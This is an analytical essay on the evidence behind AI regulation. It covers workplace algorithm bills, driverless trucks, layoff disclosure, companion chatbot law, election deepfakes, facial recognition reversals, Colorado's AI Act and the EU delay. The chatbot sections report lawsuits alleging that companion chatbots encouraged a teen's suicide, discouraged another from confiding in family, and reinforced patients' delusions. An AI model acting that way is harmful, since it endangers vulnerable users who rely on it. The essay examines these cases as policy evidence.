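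The senate passed the bill 27 to 10 and the assembly 45 to 17, according to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025). Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. He agreed that unregulated use could hurt workers in certain cases and did not ask for proof of harm, though he had for Senate Bill 1047. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools", and to a ban on relying mainly on customer ratings. He also thought forthcoming privacy regulations partly covered the matter, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

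McNerney tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 947. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) lists the provisions that had been cut, including the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings. The main new evidence was a survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells résumé tools. It found that 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and that 20% of those, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. The survey addresses how common the practice is, but managers may count asking a chatbot for advice as using AI, and the survey didn't measure how many of the decisions were wrong.

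Witnesses at the hearings gave more specific examples. In CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026), a transcript from April, Shane Gusman of the Teamsters described cameras that report drivers as drowsy when they turn to watch a pedestrian. Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce gave a counterexample in which sensors repeatedly flag a forklift driver for speeding, a manager watches and sees nothing wrong, and the alerts resume once the manager leaves. Hoffman argued that the bill would prevent the employer from disciplining the driver because nobody could corroborate the alerts.

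Both examples are plausible, but they support different rules. The drowsiness camera needs a person to check it because it infers a state of mind. A speed sensor measures something simple and may be more reliable than a manager whose presence changes how people drive. Hoffman nonetheless told the committee, "I think there should be a human in the loop". The two sides disagreed mostly about how heavily an employer had to rely on a tool before the duty applied.

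Senator Dave Cortese, a lawyer, argued for human review on the grounds that a worker can call a manager to testify at a disciplinary hearing but cannot question a machine. This argument does not depend on error rates.

Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. Evidence of harm had hardly changed in the year since the veto, but the text was narrower and he had less political leeway. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told him his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for his expected presidential campaign. He signed seven of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the amendments or the politics mattered more.

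Another bill he signed bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions. Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) cites polls in which workers across the political spectrum strongly favour such rules. The polls are relevant to the argument from democratic choice, but they don't show whether many people lose their jobs because of empathy scores.

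### Drivers in driverless trucks

The Teamsters also sponsored Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Highway safety advocates supported it, and driverless technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Newsom vetoed it in 2023, saying existing regulation was sufficient, and vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, a year later.

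The legislator who introduced AB 2286 based the safety case on smaller driverless vehicles, telling the California State Assembly that they had blocked traffic, driven through emergency scenes and caused accidents, and that trucks could do more damage. This is a sensible reason for care, but it includes no crash rate for trucks and no comparison with human drivers. Newsom's reply didn't show how safely the trucks drove either. In the AB 2286 Veto Message (Newsom, 2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them.

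If trucks with human drivers have about two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to cover about 150 million miles without a fatal crash before statisticians could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. Driverless trucks could not cover any of those miles in California while the state prohibited them.

The bills would have produced some evidence. La's *Regulate driverless trucks* explains that AB 316 would have required manufacturers to report collisions within 10 days and to file yearly reports on when the automation was deactivated. The state would have reported to the legislature by 2029 or five years after testing began. AB 2286 would also have required a report on safety and employment, according to CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). With an operator on board, researchers could have counted how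 often that person had to take over, at little risk to anyone else. But the operator's wage is much of what driverless trucks are supposed to save, so companies saw the requirement to have an operator as a ban on their product.

The unions also said openly that jobs were at stake. Gonzalez estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California, Fortune (2023) reported, and promised to fight "to make sure that robots do not replace human drivers". A legislature may legitimately protect jobs. But if driverless trucks prove safer, the safety argument no longer holds, while the jobs argument gets stronger because companies will buy more of the trucks. A bill that rested on both left unclear which finding would end the requirement.

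Newsom wrote that the bill's backers had not accepted the several rounds of amendments his office offered. He preferred rules from the Department of Motor Vehicles, whose 2024 draft proposed phased permits with set testing periods and mileage. That plan would also have generated evidence, and the regulator rather than the unions would have decided when drivers could leave the cab.

### A question no employer answered yes

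In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review.

If every employer had answered honestly and automation had played a part in one layoff in 20, the chance of no ticks in 160 notices would be about 1 in 3,700. If it had played a part in one in 100, the chance would be 20%. So either automation contributed to very few of these layoffs or some employers did not report it.

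Employers have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs an HR software company, told Bloomberg that doing so carried "real reputational risk", in an interview excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

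Companies cite AI freely outside these forms. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs, counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Giella. That was 21% of all cuts, and the count for the same months of 2025 was 54,694. These figures don't directly contradict New York's, since they cover the whole country and mostly a later period, and a few large companies could account for many of the jobs. They also rest on employers' own explanations. An executive may prefer to tell investors that AI is replacing staff rather than admit that sales are falling, but prefer to cite falling sales on a state form.

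The form also cannot record jobs that employers never fill. A company that used to hire ten graduates a year and now hires none has laid off nobody, so it files no notice. This matters because findings about AI's effect on jobs conflict most for new entrants.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They compared young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with other workers at the same firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of older workers in those jobs had held steady or grown. Comparing people within a firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally, but not causes that affect junior programmers in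 particular, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached the opposite conclusion for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared changes for workers who did and did not take up chatbots. Differences in employers' policies helped them separate cause from effect. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. The linked records are a strength, but the data end in 2024, and the main estimates follow people who already had jobs.

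The two findings can both be true if employers kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners. A state could check by asking employers for yearly hiring figures by occupation and age, which are harder to misrepresent than the reasons employers give for staffing changes. New York's legislature took a step towards this in June 2026, when it passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on AI's effect on hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors then had to campaign for the governor's signature.

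California's Senate Bill 951 extends the state's layoff notice. From July 2027, employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and the state must publish quarterly totals and study AI's effect on hiring. The study is more promising than the totals, which depend, as in New York, on employers admitting that AI caused the layoffs.

### A study ordered after the rules

New York City's Local Law 25 of 2026 requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect hiring and daily work, and to consider any feedback it has received from staff. The study covers only the city's own employees. The City Council passed the law in December 2025, four years after its law on hiring audits.

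The city at least knows who its employees are and can find out which software it uses, so it won't face the problem of private employers deciding that a law doesn't cover them. But the law sets no date for finishing the study. The report is due within three months of the study's completion, and then the law expires. The department could comply with a few pages of general impressions, because the law doesn't require a comparison group, error rates or a list of tools. It also doesn't name unions among the bodies to consult, although the department may include them.

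### Whether bargaining brought out facts

The argument from democratic choice does not require the missing statistics, but it depends on how well the unions represent the workers. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and most of the people these laws cover never voted for the groups that negotiated the laws.

Senate Bill 947 also favours unionised workplaces. The June version exempted employers whose union contract expressly waives the law and protects workers from algorithmic management. Unions can defend this by arguing that a contract can fit a particular workplace better than a statute. But the exemption also gives unions something to trade in bargaining, and it is unavailable to employers without a union.

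Bargaining did bring out facts where workers could see the harm themselves. State regulators did not know how long the walk to a warehouse bathroom took, and workers' complaints later guided their inspections. In talks over automated discipline, employers also had to explain how they used the tools, which no survey had made them do. Driverless trucks were not yet operating in California, so drivers had no experience with them to report, and the unions' estimate of lost jobs took the place of evidence about safety. New York put its question about layoffs only to employers, who had a reason to answer no.

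But workers often can't see the software either, so unions need information from employers before they can contribute much. One of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2026 would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members (Merchant 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). It would have cost less than most of the rules he signed, and it would have let unions ask for error rates while the employer could still choose a different product.

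## How well striking cases foretell measured harm

Warehouse workers could tell California's legislators what happened to them on every shift. Laws on companion chatbots and election deepfakes began with much less evidence, a few deaths for chatbots and a few faked recordings for deepfakes. Legislators took these cases as signs of wider harm. Researchers have since measured parts of each harm, so it is possible to check how well the cases predicted it.

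### Two deaths and a statute

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. According to a press release from California State Senator Steve Padilla, she claimed that the company had drawn her son in with addictive design and that the chatbot had encouraged him just before he died.

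Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 on January 30, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2025), and Garcia testified for it at several hearings. In August, while the bill was in the assembly, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI, saying ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. Fifteen days later the assembly passed the bill 59 to 1, and the senate agreed to the final text 33 to 3 the next day, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Newsom, who had asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, signed Senate Bill 243 on October 13.

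The law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York had already passed similar safety and transparency rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

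SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the bill was opposed by some technology groups and by some child protection groups, which thought it had become too weak. Common Sense Media, which had supported it, preferred a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill on the same day, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors.

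Whether a chatbot contributed to either death remains unsettled. In response to the Raines, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged their son to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both sides' accounts could be true. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

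### What a count of distressed users can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two weeks after Newsom signed the law, estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

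OpenAI's numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. In a federal survey, about 1.5% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2022. If each of them spent five weeks of the year planning, about 0.14% would have been planning in any given week, which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure. If most episodes are shorter, or many people never mention them to a chatbot, OpenAI's figure looks high. Nobody knows which is true, and most ChatGPT users are not American adults.

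The same problem applies to deaths. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have written to it about how they felt. Distress may lead people to use a chatbot, or loneliness may cause both the distress and the chatbot use.

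In a survey of about 21,000 US adults, which Roy Perlis and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026, people who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

### What the experiments found

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first long trials, randomly assigning 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. The differences between the versions were modest. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This link with time spent has received the most attention, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot. The trial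 also had no group without a chatbot.

In trials with about 3,500 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues did vary the behavior that worries legislators, which is how much a chatbot seems to want a relationship with the user. A month of daily conversations produced no discernible benefit to mental or social health, though some users kept wanting the chatbot even after they enjoyed it less.

A chatbot designed by clinicians can help. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, people with depression who used it improved by 6.1 points on a standard symptom scale, compared with 2.6 points for a group on a waiting list. The effect was large, at about 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. Staff also watched the conversations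 for signs of danger, which doesn't happen when a teenager talks to a companion app.

None of these trials could have detected a rise in suicides like Setzer's and Raine's. About 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide in a year, so a four-week trial of 981 people would average fewer than one attempt. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a 10% rise in attempts would take roughly 270,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 10% rise in suicide deaths would take about 18 million in each.

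No university can run a trial of that size, but a company with 800 million users could. It could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves before extending the safeguard to everyone. The main obstacle is that the company doesn't know what happens to users after they log off, and health agencies hold the hospital and death records. With users' consent, researchers could link those records to the company's usage data. They could also compare the chatbot use of people who died with that of similar people who did not, which needs far fewer subjects but is more open to bias.

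Health records alone give a cruder measure of harm. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot had harmed them, for example by reinforcing delusions. That count is a minimum, because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots. The records also don't show how many patients used one.

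### What the conversations added

Transcripts are better evidence than a bare report of a death because they contain the chatbot's replies. The failures they recorded turned out to be repeatable. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most*, posted the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August 2025 version of the model scored 0.273 out of 1 on tests about mental health emergencies and 0.507 on tests about emotional reliance. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976.

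OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent ordinary use, because the tests concentrate on difficult conversations. The rates don't measure how often harm occurs, but they do show that the fault was common under the conditions the families described, and that a company could fix much of it within about two months. Someone deciding whether to require a safeguard needs those two facts more than the number of deaths.

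### The deception that mostly did not come

In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate, and California passed its own law that autumn. The most notorious doctored political video of that year appeared to show Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, slurring her words. Its maker had slowed down real footage, so the video was evidence about video editing rather than AI.

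A better example came in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns by the end of the 2024 election, and many required disclaimers on synthetic media published close to a vote.

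The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) reported that the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major votes. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. In Indonesia, for instance, a party openly used AI to show the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates, according to Michigan Public.

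These counts have gaps because phone calls, such as the one in New Hampshire, and private messages are harder to find than viral posts. Still, a deepfake has to reach many voters to swing a national election, and a deepfake that widespread is hard to hide. The shortage of cases in 2024 is therefore fairly good evidence that mass deception did not happen.

The low spending on AI-generated political ads in 2024 was a poor guide to 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 cycle. By September 4, 2026, it had found at least 164 of them, costing just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported 220 ads and at least $137 million by mid-October. After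 the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million.

The disclosure laws had a limited effect. Thirty states required some kind of disclaimer by October, but only 27% of the ads carried one. Some of the rest didn't need one, because many state laws cover only deceptive content. The true share is probably lower, because the project finds some AI ads by searching for disclaimers and can easily miss well-made ads that don't have them.

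Spending on AI-generated ads measures how much campaigns use them, but is little guide to whether they deceive voters. In one of the best-known ads, from the Texas Republican Ken Paxton, a synthetic James Talarico delivered remarks that Talarico had mostly made himself, with some wording changed and some context missing, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Talarico won the Senate seat. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, lists him among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. His victory doesn't prove that the ads had no effect, because he might have won by more without them, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms regardless of its ads.

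Researchers may also have been wrong to focus on counting deepfakes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) points out that most earlier work concentrated on deceptive deepfakes and did not establish how candidates use AI for ordinary content. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss real recordings as fake, rather than that AI will dupe people. A count of deepfakes would miss such cases, because the recordings are real.

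Voters also get wrong answers without anyone trying to deceive them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey finding that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election, and another researcher's finding that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92% to 95% of the time. If each of those roughly 21 million adults asked one such question, more than a million got a wrong answer, though no single error would make the news.

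### What the courts made of it

California returned to the subject in September 2024, after a YouTuber, Christopher Kohls, used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of one of her campaign ads. Elon Musk shared the video, and Newsom said such a video should be illegal. One new law barred people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. Another required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed them.

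Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law within about two weeks, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also struck down the platform law, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

When a state restricts speech because of its content, judges expect it to identify an actual problem and show that nothing milder would solve it, so they can strike down a law for lack of evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies behind it showed correlation, not causation. Companies may try the same argument against chatbot laws, though the signs so far are mixed. The judge in Garcia's case declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected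 speech.

A duty to label is easier to defend than a ban, and it doesn't depend on anyone having been fooled. In a poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. That supports a rule based on rights or democratic choice, whatever the counts are.

### How much one case should count

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool and Robert Williams's arrest each showed that a failure was possible, without showing how often it happens. But a single case is sometimes very strong evidence, and a short calculation shows when.

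Suppose legislators think there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, causing one death a year per 10,000 users, and a 90% chance that it is nearly harmless, causing one per 10 million. With 10,000 users, a dangerous product would have a 63% chance of causing at least one death in a year, and a nearly harmless one would have a 0.1% chance. After one death that the product clearly caused, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to about 99%.

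If the product had 800 million users, the dangerous version would cause 80,000 deaths a year and the nearly harmless one 80. Both would produce a striking case almost at once, so the first case should leave the estimate at about 10%. If people reported every death, the count would show which version the product was. But if they reported only one in 1,000 deaths from the dangerous version, it would also have 80 known deaths, and nobody could tell it from the nearly harmless version with every death reported.

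This example assumes that everyone knows the product caused the death. Doctors came close to knowing this about thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, because the limb defects it caused are otherwise extremely rare. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride needed only a short letter to *The Lancet*, reporting severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, against about 1.5% normally. A similar letter about chatbots and suicide would be much weaker evidence, because suicide is common without chatbots.

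Lawsuits are an especially incomplete form of reporting, since a family has to find the conversations before it can suspect the chatbot. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week, but their suits are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages.

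### The cost of waiting for a rate

Parents who have lost a child can fairly reply that legislators who wait for rates of harm are accepting more deaths in the meantime. They are right about the main duties in Senate Bill 243. Referring a suicidal user to a crisis line costs very little, the legislature can repeal the duty, and the transcripts and test scores had already shown the fault it addresses. Even a small chance of preventing deaths therefore justifies the duty, and knowing the rate would not have changed that.

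The reply is a weaker argument for banning minors from companion chatbots, because a ban could cause deaths as well as prevent them. In a survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those said it had helped. That doesn't show that their mental health improved. But if some of them would otherwise have told nobody, a ban could harm them, and their families would have no transcript to bring to a hearing. To decide on a ban, legislators do need to know how often chatbots help and how often they harm.

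They could have started collecting that information while the safeguards were in force. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that amendments to California's companion chatbot bill had removed a requirement for operators to track and report how often their chatbots brought up suicide with users. The law still requires an annual report, with certain requirements phased in by July 1, 2027, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators must give the state the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but not the number of people who used the chatbot, which would add one line to each report. If referrals double, the state won't be able to tell whether more users were in distress, the software got better at noticing, or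 the company grew.

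## What happens to early rules after they pass

Legislators who pass a rule on thin evidence often promise to revisit it once they know more. Enough AI rules have now changed that it is possible to check why. The oldest are the city bans on police facial recognition. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reported roughly 18 bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and no new ones from 2022 through mid-2023. By then, some cities had already repealed theirs.

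### New Orleans counts its searches

The New Orleans city council banned police facial recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, a local news site had reported that officers were using it despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). Violent crime then rose while the police force shrank. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and a coalition of more than a hundred businesses and local groups pressed for repeal, and in July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to lift the ban.

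Before the repeal, council members asked the police for evidence. The police replied that they had not tracked how they used the software or whether it helped, according to a Politico investigation, *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'* (Ng, 2023). Neither side had figures, so fear of crime and organised lobbying drove the repeal.

The opponents did win a reporting law, which the council passed unanimously that August. For each request, the police must record the officer, the crime, the grounds for suspicion, the suspect's demographics, the supervisor who approved it, any match, and how the investigation ended.

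Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reports that the police ran 13 searches between October 1, 2022 and July 1, 2023, none of which led to an arrest. Five searches produced a possible match, but two of the matches were wrong, and in a third case detectives arrested someone other than the person matched. Ng's count, which covers nearly a year, is 15 searches, six matches (three of them wrong) and one arrest, in September 2023. Only one of the 15 searches was for a white suspect.

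These numbers are too small to show how accurate the software is. Three wrong matches out of six are consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%. The 13 searches without an arrest aren't very surprising either. At New York's rate of about one arrest for every seven requests, 13 searches would produce none about 14% of the time. But the reports are evidence against the main argument for repeal, which was that the police needed the software to bring down violent crime, because a tool that detectives use 15 times a year can't do that. The reports also offer some support for the safeguards, since detectives caught all three wrong matches before arresting anyone.

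The figures changed no votes. JP Morrell, a councillor who had opposed the repeal, told Ng that he would not propose a new ban without a majority. Eugene Green, who had introduced the repeal, said that solving one crime in ten years without any abuse would be "a victory for the citizens of New Orleans". That position is coherent if searches use few resources and do no harm, but it means that showing they are rarely useful could not persuade him.

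The reports also left out the larger programme. They covered a handful of searches, while officers were getting live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with about 5,000 cameras, some 200 of which can run facial recognition. The *Washington Post* revealed this in May 2025. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April and then asked the council to loosen the rules. She said facial recognition had helped identify one of ten escaped prisoners. The sponsor of a looser ordinance withdrew it in August 2025.

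The pause may not have held. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025. The police dismissed a complaint about this, saying it was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against the technology, but the emails came from the police department's records. As with New York's hiring audits, the people the law was meant to bind decided what it covered.

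### Virginia, California and San Francisco

Virginia barred local and campus police from using facial recognition in 2021, after news that officers in Norfolk had used it without most city councillors knowing. A year later the legislature replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses. Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* reports that Ryan McDougle, the senator who toughened the original bill, had wanted time to write more careful rules, while Scott Surovell, who sponsored the replacement, thought the legislature had barely discussed McDougle's amendments. Surovell also pointed out that state police could still run searches for local departments. Most members of both parties backed the new law. The reversal happened more because the ban was hastily written and police wanted the software back than because of any data.

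The new law was supposed to supply the data by requiring departments to publish 12 kinds of information every year and a state agency to analyse it by November 2025. The agency's report, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2025), contains no analysis of use and no recommendations because no department had reported a search in 2023 or 2024.

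The agency then surveyed the departments. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, three said they had used facial recognition. Two of them had withheld the details because investigations were still open, which the law allows, and the third didn't know it had to report. Among the departments that had never considered the software, 67 cited a lack of money and eight cited the state's policy or reporting requirements. These rules probably weren't what kept most of them from using it.

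Virginia's legislature should have put the expiry date on the law's permission rather than its reporting duty. The duty ended on July 1, 2026, but the permission seems to have remained in force. The campus police section due to take effect that day still lists the authorised uses, according to Justia's *2023 Code of Virginia* (2023).

In 2019 California passed a three-year moratorium on police using facial recognition with body cameras. Phil Ting, the assembly member who co-sponsored it, told Governing that he could not have got the votes for a longer one. A bill to renew it failed by two votes, so the moratorium lapsed without any finding that the software had become safe or that the moratorium had done harm. Ting complained that this left the state without any safeguards.

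San Francisco voters changed the city's rules in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets the police try new surveillance technology for a year before the supervisors approve a policy for it. The measure did not repeal the 2019 ban on facial recognition, though opponents feared it would let the police get around the ban. The city still had no figures on facial recognition. Supporters campaigned on crime, with money from technology executives, even though reported crime in the city had fallen overall in 2023.

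### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. It covered "high-risk" systems used for decisions such as hiring, lending and medical care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Those businesses also had to assess the effects of their systems, review them every year and give people a way to appeal.

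Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI bill on May 17, 2024 "with reservations". His administration had asked the sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, to set up a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis feared that the law would stifle innovation and wanted the legislature to amend it, following evidence-based recommendations, in the 21 months before it took effect. The attorney general's office worried instead that the bill contained too few guardrails.

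The long delay before Colorado's AI law was due to start could have been used to correct it, but it mostly helped opponents organise. Legislators failed to amend the law in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that summer they changed only the start date, from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to intervene, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

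Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the senate and 57 to 6 in the house, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Under the new law, businesses must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and explain the software's role if the decision goes against them. Those people can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

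EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the provisions the legislature removed, including the duty to avoid discrimination, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC, a privacy group, regrets all of these removals. The last two should also bother people who want to wait for evidence, because the assessments and reports were the parts of the law most likely to show whether the AI systems it covered discriminate. Companies must still keep compliance records for three years, and an investigator could ask for them, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

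The 2024 act was repealed before it applied to anyone, so the repeal can't have been based on how it worked in practice. Its replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Lobbying, a lawsuit and federal hostility to state AI laws explain most of the change, though Polis had sincere doubts about the cost and had voiced them from the beginning.

The argument has since moved to the detailed rules. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties, and complained that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber's objections are predictable, since it also opposed the 2024 act. But it is right that a cost estimate would help, and the state has had more than two years to make one.

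### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act treats some uses as high-risk, such as software that screens CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications. Most duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into products until August 2, 2028.

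The EU's main official reason for delaying its AI rules was that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines that turn the law's general requirements into specific steps, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The EU also wanted to simplify the law and reduce the burden on business, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European standards bodies had indeed missed their deadline, but companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

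Critics such as European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, replied that the wider package rolled back promised rights. The delay does mean that a job applicant whom software rejects in 2027 won't have the protection that the 2024 law had scheduled. Legislators could instead have postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards and kept the original date for the rest, such as entering high-risk systems in the EU's public database. The database would at least have shown who was using which systems.

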